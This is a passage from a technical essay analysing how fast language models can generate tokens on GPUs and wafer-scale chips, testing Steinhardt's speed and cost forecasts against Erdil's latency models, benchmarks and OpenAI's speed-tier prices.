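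Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2.6 are more relevant to Steinhardt's forecast because they are large models. They reached 116 and 118 times human speed, just short of the 125 he forecast, and Llama did so 17 months after his post. Neither was the strongest model of its time, though, and Steinhardt was forecasting the speed of a frontier model.

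## Why each token takes as long as it does

During a forward pass, a graphics chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory, and far less on arithmetic. Spreading a model over many chips shortens the fetching, but the chips then have to exchange results at almost every step. The delay from these exchanges explains much of the gap between the speeds Steinhardt thought possible and those that services on graphics chips reach.

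### One pass on one chip

A language model consists mainly of large matrices of weights, with several in each layer. The chip turns the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers, multiplies the list by the first matrix, feeds the result into the next multiplication, and continues through all the layers. The last result gives a probability for every possible next token.

The weights are stored in the chip's main memory, and the chip has to move them onto the processor before the arithmetic units can use them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only about 50 megabytes of cache, the fast storage on the processor. Almost none of a large model stays in the cache from one token to the next, so the chip has to read the weights again for each one.

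Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second and its speed on one-byte numbers as 1,979 teraflops, or trillion operations per second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so for a single request:

- reading the weights takes 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB per second = 20.9 milliseconds
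- the arithmetic takes 2 × 70 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion per second = 0.07 milliseconds.

According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, the chip can load one layer's weights while it calculates with another's, so the slower of the two steps determines how long each token takes. One H100 can therefore generate at most about 48 tokens per second with this model, or 5.7 times human speed. Its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

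Actual speeds are usually well below this kind of limit. Lian and colleagues calculate a maximum of about 145 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, at two bytes per weight. A Pythia model of almost the same size reached 44 tokens per second in McKinney's test, or 30% of that maximum, and Nvidia's figure of 80 was 55% of it. *How fast can an LLM go* compares similar calculations for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta with public benchmarks, and finds that most systems reach 20 to 50% of the theoretical maximum.

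The smallest Pythia model fell much further short. An A100 should read the model's 70 million weights fast enough to generate more than 14,000 tokens per second, but McKinney measured 530. Most of the time must have gone to something other than reading weights, probably the fixed delay in starting each operation. Such delays hardly matter when one chip runs a large model, but they matter a great deal once an operator divides that model into small pieces.

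### How batching works

Once a chip has loaded some weights, it can apply them to many users' tokens before loading the next ones. In the example above, reading the weights takes 20.9 milliseconds and each request needs 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the chip can process about 300 requests together before arithmetic becomes the limit.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the general formula for this break-even batch:

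b = pC / 2M,

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's arithmetic speed in operations per second, and M its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs more reading and more arithmetic in the same proportion. With fewer requests than this, the operator wastes arithmetic capacity and nobody's tokens arrive any sooner. With more, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. At the break-even point, one H100 would produce about 14,000 tokens per second in total, while each user still received 48.

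The figure of 300 holds only for short texts. For each request, the model keeps a record of the text so far, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. The chip has to read this cache for each new token, and users can't share it because their texts differ. *How fast can an LLM go* puts the cache for the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 164 kilobytes per token of text, or about 250 megabytes for a request of 1,536 tokens.

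The weights leave only 10 gigabytes free on one H100, enough for about 40 such requests. With the memory full, each pass takes 24 milliseconds and the chip produces about 1,700 tokens per second in total, an eighth of the theoretical 14,000. Operators can make room for more requests by spreading the model over several chips.

Second, each added request adds 0.075 milliseconds of reading, slightly more than the time it adds for arithmetic. Reading therefore takes longer than arithmetic however many requests share the pass. By this calculation, memory bandwidth limits the model's speed whenever the average text exceeds roughly 1,500 tokens.

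Software agents often work with far longer texts. Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, needs 36 gigabytes of cache for one text of 100,000 tokens. Erdil calculates that when the chips handle more than seven requests of this length at once, they spend longer reading caches than reading the model. He concludes that at long contexts, memory bandwidth always limits models with the usual form of attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to earlier ones.

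Designers can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version that takes about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of the size of Mistral's, but its attention step needs several times as much arithmetic. That arithmetic can become the limit on speed at contexts of only about 10,000 tokens.

### Reading fewer weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. Taneja and colleagues ran it at one byte per weight on eight H200 chips, which have a combined bandwidth of about 38 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading the 17 gigabytes of weights used for one token takes 0.4 milliseconds, while reading all 397 gigabytes would take 10 milliseconds.

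The saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, and the choices are random, a batch of b requests reads on average this share of the expert weights:

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

For s = 32, a pass reads 3% of the weights when it serves one request, 64% when it serves 32, and 98% when it serves 128. The number of active parameters therefore determines how long reading the weights takes only when few users share a pass, though *How fast can an LLM go* treats it as what matters for the speed of sparse models.

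The arithmetic saving remains at any batch size, so these models need very large batches to use a chip's full arithmetic capacity. For Qwen3.5 on H100s, the break-even batch rises from about 300 to about 6,900, even without counting the caches. An operator who wants each user's tokens to arrive quickly will use far smaller batches and leave most of that capacity unused.

Storing the weights at lower precision also reduces the amount of data read for each token. At two bytes per weight, reading the 70-billion-parameter model at one H100's bandwidth would take 42 milliseconds, which allows 24 tokens per second. At half a byte per weight, it would take about 10 milliseconds, which allows 96 tokens per second, though this is useful only if the model still works well with such coarsely rounded weights.

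### Splitting the matrices into blocks

An operator can also divide the reading among several chips. Eight H100s that each hold an eighth of every matrix can read the 70 gigabytes in 2.6 milliseconds, which would allow about 380 tokens per second. Giving each chip a different set of layers doesn't shorten the time per token, because each token must still pass through all the chips in turn.

In his 2022 post on forward passes, Steinhardt asked how far this division could go before chips began to waste their capacity. He imagined cutting each matrix into square blocks, m numbers on a side, and giving each block to a different chip. A batch of b requests goes through together. As before, C is a chip's arithmetic speed and M its memory bandwidth; B is the network bandwidth available to it, in bytes per second. At two bytes per number, each multiplication requires a chip to:

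- receive and send 4mb bytes over the network, which takes 4mb/B seconds
- move 2m² bytes of weights and 4mb bytes of inputs and outputs through its memory, which takes (2m² + 4mb)/M seconds
- perform 2m²b operations, which takes 2m²b/C seconds.

The three activities overlap, so the slowest sets the time. To keep the arithmetic units fully busy, the memory time must not exceed the arithmetic time, which works out as

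2/m + 1/b ≤ M/C.

The smallest job that meets this condition has m = b = 3C/M. Putting that into the arithmetic time gives 2m³/C, or

54C² / M³ seconds per multiplication,

as long as the network is fast enough to keep up.

For an A100, Steinhardt used C = 312 trillion operations per second and M = 2 terabytes per second. The ideal block is then 468 numbers on a side, and a multiplication takes about 0.7 microseconds. With eight chips to a machine, the network would have to carry about 3.8 terabytes per second to keep up. He assumed a good network carries 2 terabytes per second, so the network became the limit and the time rose to 1.2 microseconds.

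He then assumed that chips reach only 30 to 50% of their rated speed and that each multiplication incurs a delay of about 1.5 microseconds, which brought the time for each multiplication to 4 or 5 microseconds. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a full pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. At that rate, the model would generate about 1,400 tokens per second, nearly 170 times human speed.

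The width of the model does not affect the result, because a wider matrix is split into more blocks, which are spread across more chips. This requires a very large installation. For typical models of the time, Steinhardt's blocks would occupy 512 to 2,048 A100s.

In the 2023 post, Steinhardt applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Its main matrices would fill 576 chips in 72 machines, which might make it 72 times as fast as on one machine. He reduced this to 30 times to allow for overhead. Memory limits GPT-3 to about 47 tokens per second on one eight-chip machine, so a 30-fold gain again gives about 1,400 tokens per second.

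### Newer chips under the same formula

The formula squares C, so a chip can do worse if its arithmetic improves much faster than its memory. Steinhardt's 2023 table uses an index based on this formula, M³/C², which fell 12-fold from the larger-memory A100 to the H100.

Most of that fall comes from comparing unlike figures. The table lists about 2,000 teraflops for the H100, but its figure of 312 for the A100 is for two-byte numbers. SemiAnalysis lists 989 teraflops for the H100 on two-byte numbers, and with that figure the index falls only threefold. It falls 2.3-fold if the H100's listed bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second also replaces the table's 3.07.

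The H100 reaches nearly 2,000 teraflops on one-byte numbers, but these also take half as long to move as two-byte numbers. Reworking the derivation for one byte changes the constant from 54 to 6.75 and gives the H100 a time of about 0.7 microseconds per multiplication, close to the A100's time at two bytes.

The table below applies the two-byte formula to later chips, whose figures come from *Hardware*, a reference card for engineers. The card's bandwidths agree with SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, which gives 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200 and up to 8 for Blackwell chips.

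| Chip | Two-byte arithmetic, teraflops | Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 54C²/M³, microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 0.62 |
| H100, Steinhardt's figures | 2,000 | 3.07 | 7.5 |
| H100, listed figures | 989 | 3.35 | 1.4 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 0.53 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2,500 | 8.0 | 0.66 |

The measure got worse with the H100, then more than recovered with the H200's faster memory, but it has hardly improved since the A100 came out in 2020. If these times were the real limit, the fastest efficient speed would have barely changed over several generations of chips.

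### Erdil's 100 microseconds

Ege Erdil reached a far lower speed in an earlier post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He argued that an AI on a chip running at a billion cycles per second doesn't necessarily think vastly faster than a brain whose cells fire at most about 100 times a second, because one cycle is too short for any useful step. On an A100, fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and from the next one 200 to 350. Including the time needed to start the operation, a matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds.

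A multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes at least about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed about 100 layers, each with two successive multiplications. At 100 microseconds each, those 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, which gives a speed of 50 tokens per second. Steinhardt's forward pass was nearly 30 times as fast on the same chip.

The main difference is the size of the job each chip receives. In 100 microseconds, an A100 at full speed performs about 31 billion operations. Steinhardt's ideal block needs about 0.2 billion, roughly 150 times fewer. He judged whether a job was large enough by bandwidth alone, and by that test his block keeps the chip fully busy. If each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however, the block would use only about 15% of the chip's capacity, well below the 30 to 50% he allowed for.

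Erdil was right that very small blocks are wasteful, but his figure of 50 tokens per second is not a speed limit. If an operator accepts the waste, 200 multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow 1,100 tokens per second, close to Steinhardt's result. Erdil used the 20 milliseconds to explain why nobody served language models much faster, but his 2025 paper reports that one company served a 70-billion-parameter Llama at about 150 tokens per second on Nvidia chips in 2024.

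Engineers have also reduced the start-up delay. A megakernel combines a whole forward pass into one program, so the chip doesn't launch each operation separately. It also fetches the next weights early. On eight H200s, Taneja and colleagues' megakernel was 2.2 times as fast as vLLM with Qwen3.5 and 1.3 times as fast with a small Llama model.

### The delay of synchronizing chips

Neither calculation properly accounts for the time chips spend waiting for one another. When several chips each hold part of a matrix, each may compute only part of every sum in the result. The chips then have to add their partial sums and share the totals, an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can begin.

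When the chips serve one user, they typically exchange only 4 to 8 kilobytes at a time. Nearly all the delay comes from signals travelling between chips and from checks that every chip is ready, so a network with more bandwidth barely helps. In training, or with large batches, chips can calculate one part of the work while they exchange another, but a small batch involves too little calculation to cover the wait. Splitting the exchange into smaller pieces doesn't solve this either, because each piece incurs the delay again.

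Erdil's 2025 paper, written at the research group Epoch AI, takes up Steinhardt's argument by name. It asks why companies don't serve models far faster if splitting them is so cheap, and answers that the delay grows with the number of chips. The simple version of his model, for short texts and batches below the break-even point, is:

time per token = 2ht(√n − 1) + pP / nM.

Here h is the number of successive all-reduces in a pass, t the delay between two neighbouring chips (about 1 microsecond), n the number of chips and P the number of parameters. The first term is the waiting time, which rises as chips are added, and the second is the time to read the weights, which falls. Beyond the number of chips at which the two balance, adding more makes the model slower.

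Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, with two bytes per weight and four all-reduces in each of its 80 layers, runs fastest on 26 H100s. Each token then takes 1.6 milliseconds of reading weights and 2.6 of waiting for all-reduces, for a maximum of 234 tokens per second. With 52 chips, reading would take only 0.8 milliseconds but waiting would take 4.0, and the speed would drop to about 209. For GPT-3, the same formula gives a maximum of 148 tokens per second, about a tenth of what Steinhardt's 30-fold gain implies, even though Erdil assumed a newer chip.

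The model also explains why faster memory helps less than the single-chip example suggests. The H100 has 64% more bandwidth than the A100, but in the more detailed version of Erdil's model, the top speed for Llama 3 70B rises only 15%, from 132 to 152 tokens per second. Halving the bytes per weight doubles the top speed on one chip but raises it by only about 26% across many chips. Bandwidth matters more for long texts because the chips have much more cache to read.

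If larger dense models add depth and width in the usual proportions, Erdil's formula implies that time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's best results for its PaLM models fit this closely, at 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters and 32 with 540 billion. Steinhardt was right that depth adds more time than width, but width also adds some because the extra chips it requires have to be synchronized.

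### How short the delay can be

Erdil's detailed model uses delays from the tuning file of Nvidia's communication software. An all-reduce takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and longer with more chips, especially when it crosses between machines. For eight chips in one machine, the formula gives about 15 microseconds. For the smallest installation in Steinhardt's range, 512 chips in 64 eight-chip machines, it gives about 39 microseconds, even though only some of the chips take part in each all-reduce. With one all-reduce after each of 160 multiplications, a pass would include more than 6 milliseconds of waiting, almost nine times as long as the whole pass in Steinhardt's estimate.

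These delays are probably longer than those in the best current systems. Erdil's detailed model could not account for the speed of the fastest commercial Llama 3 70B service without speculative decoding, and he said that providers might also have faster communication software than he had assumed. Measurements from 2026 support the possibility of faster communication. On eight H200s, Taneja and colleagues timed a standard all-reduce at 5.11 microseconds, a third of what the formula gives.

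Even so, the time chips spend waiting for each other adds up. Taneja and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a batch of one. Going from one chip to eight gave it eight times the bandwidth but reduced the time per token only from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, or about 700 tokens per second. When they removed the all-reduces, which makes the output useless but shows how much time they take, the model ran 43% faster. Each token still took several times as long as reading the weights should take, so synchronization did not account for all of the lost time.

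Of the 5.11 microseconds, 3.15 went on two checkpoints at which every chip waited for the others, one before the exchange and one after. Taneja and colleagues' SiFAR method removes most of this waiting with three changes:

- The chips alternate between two storage areas, so no chip can overwrite numbers that another is still reading. This makes the second checkpoint unnecessary.
- The switch that connects the chips adds up the partial sums itself and sends each chip the total, which reduces the data each chip has to receive.
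- Each chip starts fetching without first confirming that the others are ready. It checks a marker that arrives with the data and repeats the exchange if any chip was late.

This works because the chips all run the same operations and stay closely synchronized after the first exchange of each pass. The all-reduce then took 2.44 microseconds. The small Llama model ran 18.6% faster, and Qwen3.5 ran 13.1% faster.

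*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, models near-ideal systems with still shorter delays. The systems have up to 128 chips, each with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The model assumes that an exchange among more than 16 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, and it ignores software overhead. Under these conditions, a single user would get up to 2,100 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and up to 776 from the 405-billion-parameter version.

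Steinhardt happened to allow for the same delay of 1.5 microseconds. With that delay, his 1,400 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model looks attainable, and it does not necessarily require a batch of one. In Davies and colleagues' model, slowing the 70-billion-parameter Llama by less than 10%, to about 1,900 tokens per second, lets the system serve enough users at once to raise total output per watt nearly 30-fold at short contexts.

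The disagreement over the fastest possible speed thus depends heavily on a few microseconds of delay. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 48 H100s, Erdil's detailed model has a delay of about 22 microseconds and gives a maximum of 122 tokens per second, even with speculative decoding. Replacing the 1.5 microseconds in Davies and colleagues' model with 22 cuts their result from 776 tokens per second to about 110.

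Davies and colleagues' assumption is hard to meet today. They based it on other kinds of fast links, and SiFAR took 2.44 microseconds for just eight chips in one machine. Newer racks that connect 72 chips directly should at least avoid the slow steps between machines.

The figures for mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is only 52 tokens per second on eight chips, roughly the speed if the system read all 671 billion parameters for every token. Generating a token for a single user requires reading only a small fraction of them, so the true limit should be much higher.

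Steinhardt's assumption about dividing matrices into blocks has held up best of his main ones, since operators now routinely split models this way. His assumption that large batches can keep the arithmetic units busy fails for long texts, as he partly foresaw. His most consequential error was to treat bandwidth and arithmetic as the only serious limits. He knew that delay would eventually matter and estimated it at a few microseconds per layer, but he left it out of the formula and did not account for its growth with the number of chips.

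The fastest reported speeds for large models on Nvidia chips fall between the two early estimates. The vLLM team's 230 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's maximum of 300 for GPT-6 Astra equal 3.3 to 4.3 milliseconds per token. That is about five times Steinhardt's estimate of 0.7 milliseconds and about a fifth of Erdil's estimate of 20. If either service used speculative decoding, each full pass took longer than the time per token.

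Faster memory would help, but with diminishing returns. Davies and colleagues estimate that future memory designs, including some that keep the whole model on the processor, could reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with texts of 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, synchronization takes up a growing share of each pass. They conclude that 10,000 tokens per second, or 1,200 times human speed, would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms, such as ones that generate several tokens at once.

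## What extra speed costs

Steinhardt expected buyers to get 25 times the speed for 5 times the price. In late 2026, OpenAI charges 6 times its standard price for a tier that runs GPT-6 Astra 6 to 8 times as fast, so buyers pay roughly in proportion to speed, a much worse deal than he predicted. But prices are only indirect evidence of what it costs to produce that speed. On fixed hardware, the trade-off seems to be better than his rule predicts for small speedups and far worse for large ones.

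### Where the square comes from

The rule starts from the finest division of a model that still keeps every chip busy. Each chip holds a square block of a matrix, m numbers on a side, and applies it to a batch of m requests. If the operator divides both the block's side and the batch size by k, the chip's arithmetic, 2m³ operations, falls by a factor of k³, but the data it moves through memory, 6m² bytes, falls only by k². Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so each multiplication takes 1/k² as long as before. The arithmetic units do 1/k³ of the work in 1/k² of the time, so they run at 1/k of their capacity.

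Smaller blocks also require k² times as many chips. Each pass serves 1/k as many users but finishes in 1/k² of the time, so the installation generates k times as many tokens per second. Each chip therefore generates 1/k as many tokens per second, and each token costs k times as much. Steinhardt's forecast uses k = 5.

### Where the rule stops

Smaller blocks don't shorten the fixed delay in each operation. On an A100, the ideal block shrinks from 468 numbers to 94 at k = 5, and the rule gives about 0.03 microseconds per multiplication. Steinhardt put the delay at about 1.5 microseconds, roughly 50 times as long.

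Steinhardt had estimated that a multiplication divided as finely as is efficient takes 4 to 5 microseconds, including the delay. If everything except the delay took no time, the model would be only about three times as fast. He thought his rule would hold for speed-ups of at least 100-fold, but by his own figures that is impossible from this starting point. Even a fivefold speed-up (k = 5) would take 12,800 to 51,200 chips for models that he had spread over 512 to 2,048.

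A 25-fold speed-up therefore has to start from a coarser division, in which each chip has more work and the delay matters less. His default forecast of 42 tokens per second is probably such a case. That is 24 milliseconds per token, while he thought a 70-billion-parameter model could run efficiently at 0.7 milliseconds. By that estimate, an operator could speed up such a model more than 30-fold without losing efficiency. The rule overstates the efficiency lost within this range and understates the loss beyond it.

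Long texts complicate the starting point further, because chips must read each user's cache separately. Steinhardt considered a case in which these reads limited chips to 10% of their arithmetic capacity, and treated it as k = 10. The operator is then already paying for idle arithmetic units, and the default speed already includes the speedup that the rule offers in exchange.

### Fewer, faster copies

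On a fixed number of chips, making each copy k² times faster cuts total throughput by a factor of k, so the number of copies falls by a factor of k³. At k = 5, Steinhardt's 1.8 million copies would drop to 14,400, and each could do a year of human work in about three days.

Steinhardt's first figure of 360,000 copies came from dividing by 5 instead of 125. He had allowed for the loss of throughput but not for the 25 times as many tokens that each copy would generate per second. The mistake shows up in the total amount of work:

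- 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed do 9 million years of human work per year.
- 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed do 1.8 million, a fifth as much, as the rule requires.
- 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed would do 45 million, so running the chips inefficiently would have produced five times more work.

With the corrected figure, high speed is a poor choice for work that many copies can share. The fast copies would take a year to do the full 1.8 million years of work, while the slow ones would take 2.4 months.

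### What the speed tiers charge

If a tier costs c times as much and runs s times as fast, its exponent a is the number for which s = c^a, or

a = ln s / ln c.

Steinhardt's rule predicts an exponent of 2. At an exponent of 1, price rises in proportion to speed, and below 1, it rises faster than speed.

OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol for twice the price, which gives an exponent of 1.3. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens at standard speed, $100 on Fast and $300 on Ultrafast. Ultrafast's advertised speedup of up to 8 times gives an exponent of 1.2. Dividing its maximum speed by the measured standard speed gives a smaller speedup and an exponent of 1.0 to 1.1.

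Earlier tiers gave less speed for the money. OpenAI's *Speed*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, described a Fast mode that ran models 1.5 times as fast. Fast mode used credits at twice the standard rate for GPT-5.4 and 2.5 times the standard rate for GPT-5.5.

Outside measurements also suggest smaller gains than the current maximums. WorkOS, a company that makes login software for developers, ran one test task four times on each of four OpenAI services. The median speed was 56.0 tokens per second on the API's priority tier, now called Fast mode, and 39.2 on the standard tier. On the priority tier, the task took 1,052 seconds instead of 1,544 and cost $20.36 instead of $10.73. Codex Fast ran at 39.4 tokens per second, about the same speed as the standard API, but cost nearly three times as much per run.

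| Tier | Price multiple | Speed multiple | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's rule | 5 | 25 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | 2 | up to 2.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast, advertised gain | 6 | up to 8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast, maximum over measured standard | 6 | 6.1–6.7 | 1.0–1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex Fast | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex Fast | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| API priority, measured by WorkOS | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
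| Codex Fast, measured by WorkOS | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

WorkOS calculated its costs from published prices and token counts, and four runs are too few for precise ratios. But OpenAI's guarantee for GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, enterprise customers on Fast should get a median speed above 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. That threshold is about 1.5 times the standard speed of 54 tokens per second implied by the Ultrafast announcement. Fast has no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra.

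None of the tiers comes close to an exponent of 2. Steinhardt's rule implies that 6 times the price would buy 36 times the speed, or roughly 1,700 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra. If the price per token instead rose in proportion to speed, one copy running 25 times faster would replace 625 ordinary copies, and the 1.8 million copies would become 2,880 fast ones.

Ultrafast can still be worth buying. At 47 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra takes about 35 minutes to write 100,000 tokens, which cost $5 at the standard price. At 300 tokens per second, it takes under six minutes and costs $30. Excluding input charges, the customer pays an extra $25 to save about half an hour. Many companies pay more than that for half an hour of an engineer's time, including overheads.

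A smaller model provides speed at a much lower price. On the same July price list, the Fast version of GPT-5.6 Luna guaranteed 100 tokens per second and cost $2.40 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for Sol. The speed tiers are for customers who need both speed and the stronger model.

### Why prices are an imperfect test

The same speed can have several prices at once. Under its early-November rate card, OpenAI charged customers who paid with credits 6 times the standard rate for Ultrafast. Subscribers used up their included allowance 8 times as fast, which lowers the exponent from 1.2 to 1.0 even though the chips are the same.

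Promotions can move the exponent further. OpenAI charges 3 times the standard rate for Ultrafast on its newer GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027, and 6 times from March 1. If those models also run up to 8 times as fast, the exponent is 1.9 before the price rises, almost exactly what Steinhardt predicted, and 1.2 afterward.

Part of the premium may also pay for reliability. OpenAI describes Fast as both quicker and more consistent, which probably requires some spare capacity for busy periods. That capacity has limits. Once a customer sends more than a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises raising traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If traffic rises faster than that, requests may drop to standard speed and the standard price, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*.

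Ultrafast also raises GPT-6 Astra's input price, from $10 to $60 per million tokens, although the advertised speed gain is in generating tokens. If an agent reads much more than it writes, its user therefore pays a large premium for reading that may not be much faster.

The rule is also hard to apply across different hardware, because it compares two ways of running the same chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast tier runs on Cerebras chips, whose design is quite different from Nvidia's. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that the tier runs at 5 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens per second for Opus. That gap reflects different models and chips as well as the operators' choices about efficiency.

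GPT-6 Astra's tier is a somewhat better case because it runs on Nvidia chips, but some of its speed comes from software. According to Harris, OpenAI used its internal models to improve the programs that run Astra on those chips. Such improvements can make generating tokens both faster and cheaper, while the rule describes what an operator gives up for speed when the software stays the same.

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra at half the standard price through Batch and Flex, which are for work that can wait. The standard tier may therefore already include the cheapest speed gains, leaving more expensive ones for the faster tiers.

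### The trade-off on fixed hardware

A better test keeps the model and the chips the same and compares total throughput per chip with the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis publishes this comparison as curves in its InferenceMAX benchmark. An operator can choose any point on a curve by changing the batch size and the number of chips that share the model.

The table shows what Erdil's simple formula predicts at the cheap end of the range for Llama 3 70B on H100s. It assumes two bytes per weight, short texts and the same number of users in every pass, so the cost of a token is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by the time per pass.

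| Chips | Tokens per second per user | Speed, relative to two chips | Cost per token, relative to two chips | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 8 | 156 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 221 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 26 | 234 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

Using eight chips instead of two more than triples the speed and raises the cost by only about a fifth, far less than the rule implies for that speed-up. Going from 16 chips to 26 raises the speed by 6% and the cost by about half. The 26-chip arrangement is the fastest, so splitting the model further on this hardware would not give a 25-fold speed-up at any price.

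Measurements show that output can fall steeply as speed nears its maximum. In Taneja and colleagues' test of batch sizes, serving one request at a time instead of 256 raised speed 3.5-fold but cut total output by up to 70-fold, so speed rose roughly as the 0.3 power of the reduction in output. In Davies and colleagues' near-ideal system, gaining the last 10% of speed cuts output per watt nearly 30-fold.

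No single exponent describes the cost of speed. An exponent of 2 is a reasonable average over part of the curve, but what a buyer pays for extra speed depends on where on the curve the operator starts and how far the chips are from their limit. Exponents of 1.0 to 1.3 would make sense if OpenAI's standard service had already used up much of the range where extra speed is cheap, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a high profit margin on the fast tiers.

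### Serving methods that change the trade-off

Better serving software can give customers more speed for the same price, or the same speed for a lower price. Most of the best-known methods mainly raise total throughput, but an operator can turn some of that gain into speed for each user by running smaller batches.

After every pass, continuous batching gives the places of finished requests to waiting ones. Early systems started a batch together and accepted no new requests until the longest answer was complete. With eight requests, seven with answers of 100 tokens and one with 1,900, such a batch runs for 1,900 passes. It has room for 15,200 tokens but produces only 2,600, so 83% of its places are wasted.

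This shortens the queue and greatly raises total throughput. It does not make a pass faster, and fuller batches may slow each user's output a little. Yu, Jeong and colleagues introduced the method in *Orca* (2022). On a model the size of GPT-3, they reported 36.9 times the throughput of Nvidia's software of the time at the same latency.

Paged cache memory lets more requests fit on the same chips. Older systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer it might produce. The single H100 in the earlier example has 10 gigabytes left for caches. If the system reserves space for 8,192 tokens per request, at 164 kilobytes per token, only seven requests fit. If each request actually uses 1,536 tokens and paging gives it only the memory it needs, about 40 fit.

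PagedAttention divides the cache into small pages that can sit anywhere in memory, and adds a page when a request needs one. Kwon, Li and colleagues, who developed it for vLLM, found that earlier systems filled only 20 to 38% of their cache memory with actual tokens. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) reports 2 to 4 times the throughput of those systems at the same latency. The comparison included a version of Orca, so this gain was in addition to the gain from continuous batching.

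A stored cache can also save work when a customer sends the same text again, as software agents do at almost every step. The service processes only the new text, which shortens the time to first token. The saving is large enough that OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal input rate for cached text with GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Processing prompts and generating answers on separate machines prevents one user's long prompt from interrupting everyone else's answers. On eight H100s running at full arithmetic speed, a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight needs about 90 milliseconds to process a prompt of 10,000 tokens. If the same chips are also generating answers, the other users wait for longer than ten ordinary passes would take. Operators can instead split the prompt into pieces and process them between passes, but each piece still delays the other users.

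With separate machines, one group of chips processes prompts and sends the finished caches to another group, which only generates text. The cache for this prompt would be about 1.6 gigabytes, so the method needs a fast network. Users get a steadier speed, and the operator can choose the batch size and number of chips that suit each job. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) served up to 7.4 times as many requests as the best existing systems within the same latency limits, or met limits up to 12.6 times tighter.

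Spreading experts across more chips improves both speed and throughput in mixture-of-experts models. If a few chips hold all the experts, they have to load nearly every expert's weights in each pass over a large batch, yet each expert processes only a few tokens. With more chips, each chip holds fewer experts, so it loads fewer weights per pass. It also receives tokens from many more users, so it uses each weight it loads for more tokens.

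DeepSeek described a large installation of this kind in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). It used 144 Nvidia H800 chips to generate text, with two of each layer's 256 experts on every chip and spare copies of the busiest ones. Each eight-chip machine produced about 14,800 tokens per second, and each user received 20 to 22 per second. This implies roughly 90 users per chip and several hundred tokens per expert in each pass. With the same number of users per chip but only 16 chips, each expert would have processed about 45 tokens per pass.

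DeepSeek used nearly all of this gain to increase total throughput. Its users received text at about 2.5 times human thinking speed, half of Steinhardt's default forecast. The same system could have served fewer people faster, but communication delays between chips limit the possible speedup, because every layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results before the next layer can start.

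## Chips that hold the model in on-chip memory

Graphics chips store a model's weights in separate memory next to the processor, but a few companies build chips that store them on the processor itself. The best-known of these companies, Cerebras, makes the chips that run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 90 times human speed. Its design removes most of the wait for memory and shortens the delays between processors. But each chip's memory capacity is limited, so a large model needs a dozen or more of these very large and expensive chips.

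### A chip the size of a wafer

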